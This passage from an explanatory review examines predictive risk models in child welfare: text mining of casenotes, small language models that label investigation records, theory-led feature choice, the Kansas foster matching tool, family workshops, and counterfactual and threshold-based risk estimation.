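Some of the design choices may also have made the models perform worse. The researchers used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and left out AUC because it can hide which kind of error a model makes. That is a reasonable objection to relying on AUC alone, but without it we can't tell whether a model ranked the families usefully and just had the wrong cutoff. The 19 topic numbers are a very crude summary of a file. They may show that a worker wrote a lot about supervised visits, but not whether the visits went well. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that this step lost much of the detail in the notes.

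### Is going home a fair test of a risk score?

Reunification is a questionable test of a tool meant to measure the risk of maltreatment. A family can be dangerous when services begin, improve with help, and get its children back. A prediction that the children would not return home would then be wrong even though the initial assessment of danger was correct. The "not reunified" group also mixed adoptions and guardianships with cases in which the agency was still working toward reunification but had a backup plan.

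Moon and colleagues have a better argument about the final assessments, which families complete just before they leave the program. These scores should reflect whatever improvement the court is about to consider, yet models that included them still missed nearly all of the children who did not go home. One explanation the researchers suggest is that parents want their children back and the team's job is to reunite families, so both have reasons to give favorable ratings. Agencies should therefore be careful about training models on such ratings.

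The researchers go on to question tools like the AFST, but a failure to predict six or fourteen outcomes in a reunification program is very weak evidence about the AFST. That tool uses neither assessment, and it predicts removal after a hotline call rather than a return home after months of services. Its developers also tested it on thousands of cases.

### Adding notes to a hotline model

Field and colleagues, who included Putnam-Hornstein of the AFST team, ran a much larger test with a target closer to actual practice. They had 3.1 million notes from an unnamed county that uses a hotline screening model, and they rebuilt an early version of that model with and without text. The model used 818 structured predictors to predict placement within two years. The text version also used measures of how prominent each of 1,000 words was in the previous year's notes about the child.

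They tested both versions on 14,417 records, each for one child in one referral. Only 4,133 had notes to use, since many families had no recent contact with the agency. For each version, they treated the highest-scoring quarter of records as high-risk.

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| **All children** | | |
| AUC | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| Placed, but not flagged | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| Not placed, but flagged | 19.6% | 19.5% |
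| **Children with notes** | | |
| AUC | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Placed, but not flagged | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Not placed, but flagged | 31.8% | 40.3% |

Across all children, adding the text made almost no difference. Among children with notes, it led the model to miss fewer placements but raise more false alarms. Much of this change came from flagging more of these children, which always reduces misses and increases false alarms. The two-point rise in AUC is a better measure of what the text added because it doesn't depend on the cutoff, and it shows a small but real improvement.

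The model also treated having notes as a sign of higher risk. Field and colleagues found that children with notes got higher scores from the text version whether or not a placement followed. A family may have notes only because someone reported it last year, so including the notes may have counted past contact again instead of adding the intended context.

The effect of adding text on racial disparities depends on which children are compared. Among all children, the gap between the shares of Black and white children flagged as high-risk fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points, and Field and colleagues conclude that text did not worsen overall disparities. But among children with notes, text widened the gap in false-alarm rates, which were already higher for Black children than for white children, from 2.7 to 6.2 points. Text also reduced missed placements more for Black children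 than for white children. Together, these results suggest that in this group, text increased the share of Black children flagged more than the share of white children flagged.

Software that only looks for names showed a clearer racial bias. A worker might use it to search a thick file for relatives who could take in a child after an emergency removal. One widely used program, spaCy, found 73 percent of white clients' first names in the case notes but only 61 percent of Black clients' first names. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as Ruby. The best program found 98 percent of white clients' first names and 96 percent of Black clients'. If a worker relied on one of the weaker programs, a Black child might be more likely to be placed with strangers because the software had missed a relative.

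### Can language models read case records?

Field and colleagues' main risk model treated a note as a collection of words. A large language model, which is trained on a great deal of text, can use the whole sentence to distinguish "father was intoxicated" from "father denies drinking". Privacy rules generally prevent agencies from sending case records to public AI services, so researchers have mostly tested smaller models that run on an agency's or university's own computers.

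Language models are good at finding clearly defined facts. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2025) built four tests of 500 records each from Michigan investigation summaries. A model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had a kappa of 0.96 for opioids, 0.93 for substance problems in general, 0.89 for firearms and 0.74 for domestic violence. On these tests, a kappa of 0.74 means the model classified about 87 percent of the records correctly. The largest model tested scored up to 0.85 on domestic violence, close to the 0.84 agreement between the trained students who had labeled the original records.

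Half the records in each of these tests contained the fact to be detected, which makes a model look more reliable than it would be when the fact is rare. If 10 of 1,000 records involve inhalants, a model that finds all ten but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will produce about 20 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags will be right.

Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, tested a 20-billion-parameter model that identified the specific substances named in real investigation summaries. A human reviewer agreed with 92 to 100 percent of its labels for alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants and sedatives, but with only 56 percent for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants, which were much rarer. Ambiguous words also caused errors. In one record, the model labeled "acid" as a hallucinogen when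 someone had used it to prepare crack cocaine for injection.

Labels like these would be useful, since many databases record substance use only as a yes or no. But they mostly add detail about parents' problems, which the risk models already emphasize. The same is true of labels for parents' cooperation. Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, extracted these from reports in the Swiss canton of Zurich. In a test of 100 reports, their largest model agreed with two experts' joint judgment 89 percent of the time. It did better for mothers (93 percent) than for fathers (85 percent). The experts also agreed with each other less often about fathers, probably because social workers write less about them.

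The 89 percent figure is for distinguishing a documented lack of cooperation from everything else. When the model also had to separate cooperation from a lack of evidence either way, it was right 78 percent of the time. Social workers tended to write down resistance and mention cooperation only occasionally. Non-cooperation included missing appointments and not following professionals' instructions, so the label, like the Washington ratings, doesn't record a parent's reasons.

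*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes an attempt to track families' progress on their service plans, which is closer to an agency's own work. Working with a large Canadian agency, the researchers tested whether an 8-billion-parameter language model could identify the notes that showed such progress. They compared its answers with human labels for 6,031 notes from 100 cases. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for cases lasting about eight months to a year, and 0.47 for the longest.

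Some of the errors were technical. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to count any note about safety. It also missed a hospital stay relevant to a mother's mental health goal, because the note used the hospital's initials and the name of a form. A stronger model with a list of local terms would probably avoid many such mistakes, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than this one.

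Better software won't settle what counts as progress. In one case, the plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. Agency staff could see reasons for and against counting this as progress. In long cases, the plans went out of date. A parent who was supposed to spend more time with a child might be under house arrest, leaving the caseworker to deal with a crisis that the plan didn't mention. An agency would most want help with cases like these, where a label of "no progress" could be most unfair to the parent.

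Agencies are interested in text tools, but there is little evidence of what the tools achieve in daily use. Field and colleagues mention an agency that asked in 2018 for proposals for software that could search its records for relatives and for problems such as substance use. Moon and colleagues cite a software company's 2022 case study about analyzing notes in Allegheny County. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) uses the Canadian study's method and language model to produce labels, which then serve as data for a further analysis. The language model studies above all compared a model's labels with human labels, and none tested whether workers made better decisions or families did better.

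### What a perfect reader would still get wrong

Even software that read casenotes perfectly would be limited by what workers write. Saxena and colleagues warn against using casenotes to predict maltreatment for this reason. A worker who has met a family once may record a first impression, and because turnover is high, many workers have little experience to correct it. The impression stays in the file after someone else takes over the case.

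Workers also differ in how much detail they record. Moon and colleagues found that some workers who drove children to visits described how the children felt, while others wrote only about the logistics. Workers also left out details during ongoing criminal investigations. So if fear or violence is missing from a note, that is weak evidence that there wasn't any. Qi and colleagues add that experienced workers may write an analysis of the case while newer ones list events, so a model could partly learn who wrote the notes.

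Workers also write defensively because they know that a supervisor or court may read the file. Field and colleagues found notes whose explicit purpose was to justify a decision. A model trained to predict removals from such notes could learn to detect signs that a worker is preparing a case for removal, rather than signs of danger to the child.

Software can easily lose context when it reduces a note to a label. Perron and colleagues give the example of a neighbor who had "concerns" about possible drug use in a home. A caseworker who reads this can consider who the neighbor is and whether anyone else noticed a problem, but one who sees only the label "drug use: yes" can't. The Michigan researchers' model also returned the passages that supported its labels, which is a sensible precaution but helps only if someone reads the passages.

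A label can also outlast the problem it describes. The Michigan test for substance problems counted "any current or historical use", so a parent who had been sober for years could get the same label as one who was using drugs that week. The Zurich researchers marked a whole case as uncooperative if any report described a lack of cooperation, though Stoll and colleagues stress that cooperation changes over time. Both definitions may suit research on how common a problem is, but in a risk model they would create more of the permanent markers that the ACLU's auditors criticized in the AFST.

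Parents would find these markers even harder to challenge than the existing ones. A father probably knows whether he has been in jail, but Field and colleagues point out that families typically don't know what the notes about them contain and can't contest them.

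## How should practitioners, families and social work theory guide the choice of features?

Most developers of risk models have started with the records an agency already holds and looked for those that predict an outcome. In their 2020 review, Saxena and colleagues propose starting instead with a *theory of practice*, an account of how harm arises in families and how workers judge and reduce it, drawn from social work research and experience. Developers would then work out with caseworkers and families what the model should predict and what information it needs before fitting it. If the database lacked something important, the agency would have to start recording it.

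### Three ways to design around people

The proposal borrows from *human-centered algorithm design*, a framework Eric Baumer published in 2017. The framework addresses the gap between how an algorithm works and how people interpret its results. Baumer suggested theoretical, participatory and speculative strategies, each of which would change a different part of a risk model.

The theoretical strategy uses social science to choose a model's predictors. For example, research links caseworker turnover to unstable placements, so a developer would want to know how many caseworkers a family had had, even if the database didn't record the number. Theory can also suggest how predictors combine. Four publications in the review proposed theory-based designs that were not yet in regular use. These included cumulative risk models, which count the pressures a family faces at once, and a version of Structured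 Decision Making based on research into resilience, or what helps children do well despite hardship.

The participatory strategy involves the people who will use the model and the people it will score. They may want to change the target outcome as well as the predictors, since a parent and an agency director can disagree about what counts as success. In *WeBuildAI*, for example, a project outside child welfare, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with the people involved in a food donation service to design the algorithm that matches donations with recipients.

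In the speculative strategy, people imagine solutions without worrying about what current technology can do. This can change what a model is built to do. Saxena and colleagues' main example is matching foster children with foster parents who can meet their needs, instead of predicting which children will come to harm. Social workers had written about such matching for almost two decades before anyone built an algorithm for it.

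Saxena and colleagues also expect workers to be more willing to use a tool based on causal theory. This is plausible because the screening teams in Douglas County often had to guess at their model's logic, but their review doesn't report a test of it.

### The Kansas matching tool

Only one of the 50 publications in the review describes a working system built on child welfare research. TFI Family Services, a Kansas charity, developed the system, Every Child a Priority (ECAP), to match children with foster families. A worker assesses the child, and a component called the Appropriate Placement Level Indicator suggests a level of care. The software then compares the child's needs with the qualities, preferences and availability of foster families, and staff choose among the families.

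According to the 2020 review, the research behind the tool covered whether siblings could stay together and how far the child would be from home and relatives. It also covered foster parents' preferences, training and past performance, and the caseworker's caseload and training. Agencies can therefore collect much of the information that risk models omit.

TFI asked two University of Kansas researchers, Terry Moore and Tom McDonald, to evaluate ECAP. Monaco (2014), in *Business on the Hill*, reports that they studied nearly 2,300 placements from August 2010 to April 2012 and found that it increased placement stability by 23 percent. Later accounts give similar figures but describe them differently. A 2019 University of Kansas press release, *KU-backed software expanding to match children, adoptive families*, reports that children moved 22 percent less often. If children normally moved twice,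 they would now move about 1.6 times on average. A 23 percent increase in stability could instead mean, for example, that the share of lasting placements rose from 60 to 74 percent.

The accounts of the time saved are even harder to reconcile. Monaco describes a two-month reduction in the "average time of placement", which could be a bad sign if placements were breaking down sooner. KCUR's *Online Tool Helps Match Foster Children, Families* (2014) describes the measure as the time needed to place a child with a family. The university's release says children found permanent homes 53 days sooner, which would be the most useful result if correct. Casey Family Programs' *How can we improve placement stability for children in foster care?* (2018) also gives the 53-day figure, but cites a video from the company that sells the tool.

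The peer-reviewed article, *Assessing Risk of Placement Instability to Aid Foster Care Placement Decision Making* (Moore, McDonald and Cronbaugh-Auld, 2016), examined the narrower question of whether the child assessment was related to placement stability. It also compared the stability of placements inside and outside the level of care the assessment indicated. A good result would support the assessment but wouldn't show that the matching software caused any improvement.

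None of the accounts mentions random assignment. Workers may have used the software when they had time to plan and skipped it in emergencies, when placements are probably more likely to fail. The evaluators' university also had an interest in the product, because its business center and TFI created the company together. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin have since planned an outside test of the indicator's accuracy.

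By July 2019, agencies in seven states were using ECAP, and Maine was about to use it for adoptions statewide. Kansas had chosen a different company for its statewide matching system in November 2018, according to Open Minds' *Kansas DCF Awards Foster Care Placement Matching System Contract To Five Points*. Better matching can't help much if there are too few homes to choose from. News From The States' *Kansas foster care placement instability driven by older youths* reports that researchers found a shortage of residential placements in Kansas for older youths with serious behavioral problems.

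The Kansas tool is reasonable evidence that an agency can build and use a theory-based system. It provides little evidence about whether theory would improve a hotline model, because matching takes place after the agency has decided to remove the child. The evaluation also didn't compare ECAP with a matching tool whose features were chosen from the data alone.

### What families and workers asked for

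*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops on algorithms in child welfare that the researchers held in the United States in 2018. The researchers included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan of the AFST team, so the developers of data-led models have also sought families' views. Toi Āria, a New Zealand design group that helped run the workshops, counted 83 participants, including families, agency employees and service providers.

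Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from a general distrust of the child welfare system. They also disliked models that recorded only a family's problems. According to Saxena and colleagues' account of the workshops, participants worried that such a record would make workers think worse of the family and treat it more harshly. Brown and colleagues recommended greater transparency and better communication.

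Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom agencies had investigated, people who worked in child welfare, or both. After a ten-minute explanation of predictive risk models, each group discussed what an ideal system would look like and the models' pros and cons, then proposed changes.

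The study lists which participants raised each idea. The most relevant ones were:

| Request | Participants listed |
|---|---|
| Use data to evaluate the agency, its workers, reporters and services | 12 |
| Consider families' strengths | 10 |
| Leave out demographics and zip codes | 10 |
| Involve families in how agencies create and use new technologies | 10 |
| Give money to communities instead of spending it on agency services or models | 9 |
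| If a model scores families, include data on the agency, workers and services | 5 |
| Don't fully automate decisions | 5 |

Participants who didn't raise an idea may still have agreed with it, so these counts don't show how many supported it. One participant, who had worked in the system for 31 years, argued that six open cases mean the agency failed to help six times. She said that case history is "measuring the system" and reveals nothing about the family. That goes too far, since a family may have six cases partly because a child is in danger. But the number could also reflect the agency's failures, and a model that stores it only as family history doesn't separate the two explanations.

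Participants also suggested a tool for *mandated reporters*, people such as teachers whom the law requires to report suspected maltreatment. It would advise them when calling a service provider would be more useful than calling the hotline. Others wanted models to direct childcare, housing or money to families, though some feared that this would expose more families to surveillance. A parent warned that people would hide their struggles if asking for help got them labeled.

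Many participants didn't want a better model. In the survey, 19 of 32 people disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Participants proposed better hiring and training, smaller caseloads, higher pay and changes to the law. One parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish predictive models, while two child welfare workers would have abolished the agencies but kept the tools. A few participants thought that models with the right data could help while larger reforms were under way. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive risk models.

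The two teams reached different recommendations partly because they offered people different choices. According to Stapleton and colleagues, Brown's team worked with an agency and asked about specific design decisions. Stapleton's team was independent of any agency, so it could ask whether to have a model at all, but agencies didn't have to act on the answers. An agency that only asks which predictors to use won't find out how many people would rather spend the money on caseworkers.

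Neither study shows what most families think. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people, mostly Black or Latina women in New York or California, through an organization for affected parents. Their experience is valuable because Black families face investigation more often, but people with strong objections may have been more likely to volunteer. The study included few former foster youth or adoptees and no one under 18, so it largely lacked the views of the children the models are supposed to protect.

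Some of the requests are also hard to put into practice. A ban on all demographics would exclude the child's age, even though a missed meal is more dangerous for a baby than for a teenager. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers recommend using demographic data to reduce disparities. The objection to zip codes is stronger. One parent said it was unfair to judge her by how many of her neighbors had cases. A neighborhood's case rate may well predict whether the agency will open a case, but it is very weak evidence of how this parent treats her child.

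### A procedure for choosing features

Workshops can identify what a model is missing, but a developer still has to turn the complaints into data. *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* argues that qualitative research can help with this by guiding the choice of data, variables and models. Neither Saxena and colleagues nor Stapleton and colleagues set out a complete method, but their proposals suggest one:

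1. Agree on the target outcome with workers, parents and former foster children.
2. Draw a diagram of how that outcome comes about, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
3. List candidate features under five headings: child, parent, material conditions, agency and procedure. Include features that no database holds yet.
4. For each feature, ask who recorded it, whether it is valid, whether it reflects need or surveillance, whether the family can change it, and who can act on it.
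5. Write down which features to keep and why, before fitting any model.

Part of a diagram might look like this:

- lost job → unstable housing → child left in unsafe care → injury
- unstable housing → stay in a shelter → hotline call → investigation → placement
- grandmother's help → child has safe care → fewer injuries
- high caseload → late visit → worker misses the danger → injury

Unstable housing is on two of these paths. It can lead to an injury, and it can bring a family into contact with shelter staff who report them. A model that predicts placement will combine the two effects in a single weight. The second path would matter much less if the model predicted injuries instead. Each arrow is a disputable claim, and two groups of experts would probably draw different diagrams.

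The table applies the five questions to five features.

| Feature | Who recorded it? | Is it valid? | Need or surveillance? | Can the family change it? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior referral | Hotline staff, after a call | It shows a call, not maltreatment | Either or both | No | Agency |
| Missed appointment | Caseworker or clinic | It shows an absence, not the reason | Depends on the reason | Sometimes | Parent and agency |
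| Unstable housing | Caseworker, shelter or housing office | Yes, if clearly defined | Need, but easier to see in families who seek help | Rarely without help | Housing office and agency |
| Supportive grandmother | Caseworker, often only in casenotes | Depends on how much she helps | Neither: she is a strength | Partly | Family and agency |
| Worker's caseload | Agency's case system | Yes, though some cases take more work | Neither: it describes the agency | No | Agency managers |

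A developer should probably keep **prior referrals** as a feature because past reports help predict harm, but a simple count is too crude. A better version would record who called, what they alleged, what the investigator found and whether the family received any help. Five calls from one parent in a custody dispute could then count differently from five calls by a teacher, a doctor and three neighbors. A hotline model can use all of this information because it is available before the new call.

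A record of missed appointments is likely to mislead if it doesn't include the reason for each one. An agency could give workers a short list of reasons to choose from: the parent refused, had to work, had no transport, or was ill, or the agency canceled. "Unknown" should also be an option, so that workers don't have to guess. Choosing a reason would take workers' time. They might also choose one that reflects well on the agency, so parents should be able to see the entry and correct it.

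A clear definition of unstable housing, such as two or more moves in the past year, is more useful than a worker's opinion that a home is unstable. But records will still miss a family that sleeps on a friend's sofa and never contacts a shelter. How the agency uses the information matters as much as how well it predicts. If housing only raises a risk score, the family may get an investigation when it needs help with rent. Housing is a cause that agencies can sometimes address. *Foster Care*, a list of work by the University of Chicago research center Chapin Hall, includes a 2025 report that supportive housing helped homeless families leave the child welfare system.

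A supportive grandmother is the kind of strength that workshop participants wanted in the models. This feature also matters if the agency removes the child, because a systematic review cited by Casey Family Programs found that children placed with relatives had the fewest problems with instability. But workers often don't ask about relatives unless they need a placement. If the database stores "no grandmother" and "nobody asked" as the same zero, a model will penalize families whom workers hardly know. The database field therefore needs separate values for yes, no and not asked. Without this feature, a model like the AFST might include the grandmother mainly through her own history, such as an old jail booking, if the caller names her.

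**A worker's caseload** is the easiest of the five to measure, but it is known too late to use in a hotline score. Managers, not parents, can reduce it, and they don't need a family's risk score to see that a worker has 30 cases. An agency following the procedure may therefore conclude that it should record a factor and act on it without using it to judge a family.

### Does a good prediction need a theory?

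A defender of the existing models could reply that most of this work is unnecessary. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues for the view that prediction alone is sometimes enough for policy. In Kleinberg's example, you only need to know whether it will rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but you need to know whether dancing causes rain to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought.

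Hotline screening is partly a prediction problem. A screener needs to know which children are in danger, and a warning sign can help identify them even if it doesn't cause the danger. A torn school uniform, for example, could be a reason to visit even though it doesn't injure anyone. By this standard, it would be a mistake to drop a reliable predictor just because nobody could show that it causes harm.

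However, this argument works only if the model predicts what the screener wants to know. If it predicts a proxy like placement, someone has to judge whether the proxy is a good enough stand-in for danger, because fitting the model can't settle that. Choosing a response also requires an understanding of causes. To choose between rent assistance and a parenting class, a worker needs to know what is making the home unsafe. So theory seems most useful for choosing the target and the response, and less important for choosing among predictors of a well-measured outcome.

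Saxena and colleagues report that risk assessment models predict maltreatment more accurately than unaided judgment, though workers often find the models unhelpful. This is a good reason not to let experts set the weights by intuition. It is a weaker reason to stop experts from suggesting features, because software can still estimate the weights and discard features that add nothing. Without this statistical check, a theory-led model would be little better than a checklist based on expert consensus.

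Experts can also be wrong about features, as the disputed use of severity of abuse suggests. Some of Stapleton's participants wanted checklists as a simpler alternative, while others said that workers manipulate the answers to get the result they want. A panel of practitioners could turn mistaken beliefs into official features. Recording the reasons for choosing each feature and testing it would make such mistakes easier to find, but wouldn't prevent them.

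The possible loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The ACLU's audit suggests that a model can drop some groups of variables with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't test removing the family's child welfare history, which a theory-led panel might most want to cut. Researchers' preferred features may also predict poorly, as they did in the survey that followed children from birth to age nine.

Developers already give up some accuracy to meet other goals. According to Saxena and colleagues, the AFST's original team got more accurate results from several machine-learning methods but chose a simpler regression because its results were easier to explain. Data-led developers therefore use judgment too, and critics are asking them to use it earlier and to involve more people in those decisions.

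### How to compare the two approaches

No study in the 2020 review had compared a theory-led set of features with a data-led one in the same agency. A fair comparison would use the same method to fit three models to the same past cases: one with the agency's existing candidate variables, one with features that a panel of workers and families had chosen, and one with both. The panel should finish its list before seeing how well any feature predicts. A second panel could make its own list independently, which would show how much the result depends on the panel's members.

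All three models should then be tested on how well they predict hospital-recorded injuries in a later group of children, since a test on placement would favor features that reflect the agency's habits. If the combined model predicts injuries better than the existing variables alone, the new features add useful information. If it doesn't, agencies may still want the new features to decide how to help, but shouldn't expect more accurate scores from them.

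The comparison would need a lot of children. Suppose each model flags 1,000 of 10,000 children, and 200 of the 10,000 are later injured by abuse. The data-led model flags 70 of the 200 and the theory-led model flags 64. Both models flag the same 54 injured children, so the data-led model alone flags another 16 and the theory-led model alone flags another 10. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the agency couldn't conclude that using theory to choose the features had made the model worse.

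The agency should also decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept. Missing six more injured children in 10,000 would be serious, and features that are easier to explain might not justify it. They might if the new model also led workers to offer help that prevented more than six injuries. The agency can't tell from past records whether that would happen. It would have to run a randomized trial like the one in Colorado, showing some teams the data-led score and others the theory-led one, then comparing the children's injuries and the help their families received. The Colorado trial only just detected a difference between having a score and having none, so a trial of two scores would probably need several counties.

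## How could a model account for the risk posed by the system?

Even with a good set of features, a developer has to decide how to use facts about the agency. The table lists four options. One is to add these facts to a family's score, which can backfire.

| Approach | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add agency factors, such as caseload, to a family's score | Staffing records linked to past cases | Families get higher scores because their local office is overloaded |
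| Predict what will happen if the agency does nothing | Records of everything that influenced past decisions | Missing information biases the prediction, and nobody can check it directly |
| Weigh the harm of acting against the benefit | Estimates of how much each action helps and hurts | The estimates are wrong or omit harms that are hard to measure |
| Predict the agency's failures instead of the family's | Dated records of placements, services and staff | There are too few cases, or managers don't act on the results |

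### How two Danish projects defined risk

A model's design determines whose risk it measures. *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023) compares two Danish projects that both used placement outside the home as a proxy for maltreatment. Aarhus University and VIA University College ran one as a research project, and the municipality of Gladsaxe ran the other.

| | Research project | Gladsaxe |
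|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve | Caseworkers judged reports inconsistently | The municipality noticed children at risk too late |
| Who would get a score | Children whom someone had reported | All families |
| Data | 66 variables from child protection records | 44 possible indicators from nine sources, such as employment and dental records |
| First step | A person reports a concern | The software flags a family |

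In the research project, the model assessed a child only after someone, such as a teacher or doctor, had reported a concern. Danish caseworkers have 24 hours to judge how urgent a report is. The model would have given them a score from 1 to 10 and a list of the facts it was based on.

Gladsaxe wanted to find children before they showed any symptoms, ideally from birth or even during pregnancy, so it looked for risk in the parents. A missed dental appointment means little by itself, but if the parents had also been unemployed for a long time, a social worker might contact the family and offer voluntary help.

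Neither model was used in real casework. After a media controversy, the government refused Gladsaxe the exemption from data protection law that it needed. The research team decided in June 2022 to test its model only on artificial cases, after a public dispute over whether the model was legal.

Both projects started from a weakness in the agency, either that workers judged similar reports differently or that departments didn't share what they knew. Both scored families, but they could instead have modeled where workers disagree most, or which children the municipality tends to notice late.

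### Adding agency factors to a family's score

Suppose two offices each investigate 1,000 children whose family records look the same and who are in equal danger. In the north office, each worker has 15 cases, and the agency removes 4 percent of the children. In the south office, each worker has 30 cases and no time to arrange support at home, and the agency removes 8 percent.

A model without caseload would give all these children a 6 percent chance of removal. If the developers add caseload, the model gives 4 percent in the north and 8 percent in the south. It predicts removal better, but the southern families' scores are twice as high only because their local office is overloaded. If screeners then investigate more high-scoring families, they will send even more work to that office.

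The effect could also go the other way. Overloaded workers may miss dangers and remove fewer children, in which case adding caseload to the model would lower the scores of children whom the agency protects badly. Either effect is plausible under the theory behind a Norwegian study, *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems*, in which a worker's threshold for acting depends partly on the agency's routines and rules and on what other services can offer.

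Developers could avoid the trap by using caseload to fit the model but not to rank families. They would calculate every family's score as if its worker had 15 cases, which gives every child in the example a score of 4 percent. They would report the remaining 4 percentage points in the south, or 40 removals per 1,000 children, to managers. This works only if caseload explains the difference between the offices. If southern families have worse problems that the records don't show, the adjustment would hide real danger.

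Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, developed a related method for cases where some of the information that influenced past decisions can't or shouldn't be used in a score. The method first predicts the outcome from all the information, then fits a second model to approximate those predictions using only the permitted predictors. They tested it on more than 30,000 Allegheny County calls, predicting which families the agency would offer services to if it investigated. They used race and the caller's allegations only in the first step.

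The average squared error was 0.248, compared with 0.290 for a model that ignored race and the allegations from the start. This is a clear improvement, but it is only slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from predicting a 50 percent chance for every family. The method also wouldn't fully remove the effect of caseload, because it averages over the caseloads that similar families faced. If families with a certain kind of record mostly live near the overloaded office, their scores will still partly reflect the overload.

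### Predicting what happens if the agency does nothing

Ordinary models don't estimate counterfactual risk, the risk to a child if the agency does nothing, because their training data include families whom the agency helped. An invented example shows how they can go wrong:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a new report without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
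| Chance of a new report after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Families investigated in the past | 80 | 10 |
| New reports in the data | 16 | 19 |

Type A families are in twice as much danger without help, but an ordinary model would rank type B as riskier, since 19 type B families had new reports and only 16 type A families did. Type A families look safer because the agency usually investigated them and the investigations worked.

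Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, dealt with this by training a model only on calls that screeners had closed. In symbols, they estimated E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation (*Y*⁰) for a call with recorded facts *X*. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the outcome that followed whatever the agency decided. The method depends on three assumptions:

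- Investigating one family doesn't change what happens to another.
- The records include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of call had some chance of being closed.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, and no test can confirm it. In the example, it would fail if screeners had closed the 20 mildest type A calls because of something the callers said. Coston and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable because their data had more than 1,000 features per call, including the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger.

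Their data covered more than 30,000 Allegheny County calls, and the outcome was another call within six months. To test the models on all the calls, they had to estimate what would have happened to the investigated families. They used a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from the predicted risk and adds a correction for each closed call:

(actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance that screeners would close such a call

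If screeners closed a quarter of similar calls, for example, each closed call counts four times, because it also represents three they investigated. The estimate is called doubly robust because it can be right even if one of its two predictions, of risk or of the chance of closure, is wrong.

The ordinary model did better on the usual test against recorded outcomes. The two models were about equal on closed calls alone, and the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust test. Coston and colleagues also checked which model ranked children who were later placed in care higher, though neither was trained on placements. If staff had investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, they would have reached 73 percent of the placed children using the counterfactual model and only about half using the ordinary one. The AUC for placement was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for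 the ordinary model, which is slightly worse than chance.

These results show that ignoring past interventions can badly distort a model, but they don't show that this model predicts danger well. It predicts new calls, an outcome the AFST's developers dropped because it was a poor sign of danger. Hospital-recorded injuries would be a better target, since hospitals treat children whether or not the agency has investigated.

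A longer follow-up would add another difficulty, because over two years the agency will probably investigate many of the families whose first call it closed, after someone calls about them again. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where patients in the "untreated" data start treatment before researchers measure the outcome. Agencies also tend to know less about children they leave at home, as *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023) points out.

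Medical researchers disagree about how much this matters. *From algorithms to action* argues that an ordinary model's predictions assume doctors will keep making the same decisions as before, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it will improve those decisions. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reply that calling such models futile or harmful is an overstatement, because they are meant to predict an outcome, not to establish its causes. The Colorado trial supports this defense, since an ordinary score seems to have helped teams there reduce harm. Counterfactual models also have a weakness, because researchers can't validate them simply by comparing predictions with observed outcomes, as *Making predictions under interventions*, a New Zealand study of heart disease, notes.

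### When does acting do more good than harm?

Counterfactual risk can tell an agency how much danger a child is in, but not whether the agency can help. That depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the chance of serious harm if the agency does nothing;
- *b*, the harm that acting averts if it would otherwise occur;
- *c*, the harm that acting does to every family.

If the agency acts on many similar families, it averts *p* × *b* of harm per family on average and causes *c*. It should therefore act when

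*p* × *b* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* / *b*

Suppose that serious harm to a child counts as 60 points and a good service prevents half of it, so *b* is 30. If the intervention places a burden of 6 points on each family, the threshold is 6/30, or 20 percent. If services are scarce and the same intervention prevents only a sixth of the harm, *b* is 10 and the threshold is 60 percent. A family with a 40 percent risk is above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second.

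Doctors use the same reasoning. In Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues' *The threshold model revisited* (2018), the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile is the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. *Decision curve analysis revisited* uses a different rule, which counts harm only to people who didn't need treatment. The agency would then act when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which gives lower thresholds:

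| | Everyone bears the harm | Only families who didn't need help bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Good services (*b* = 30, *c* = 6) | 20% | 17% |
| Scarce services (*b* = 10, *c* = 6) | 60% | 38% |

The stricter rule suits removal better, because even a child in real danger suffers from losing her parents.

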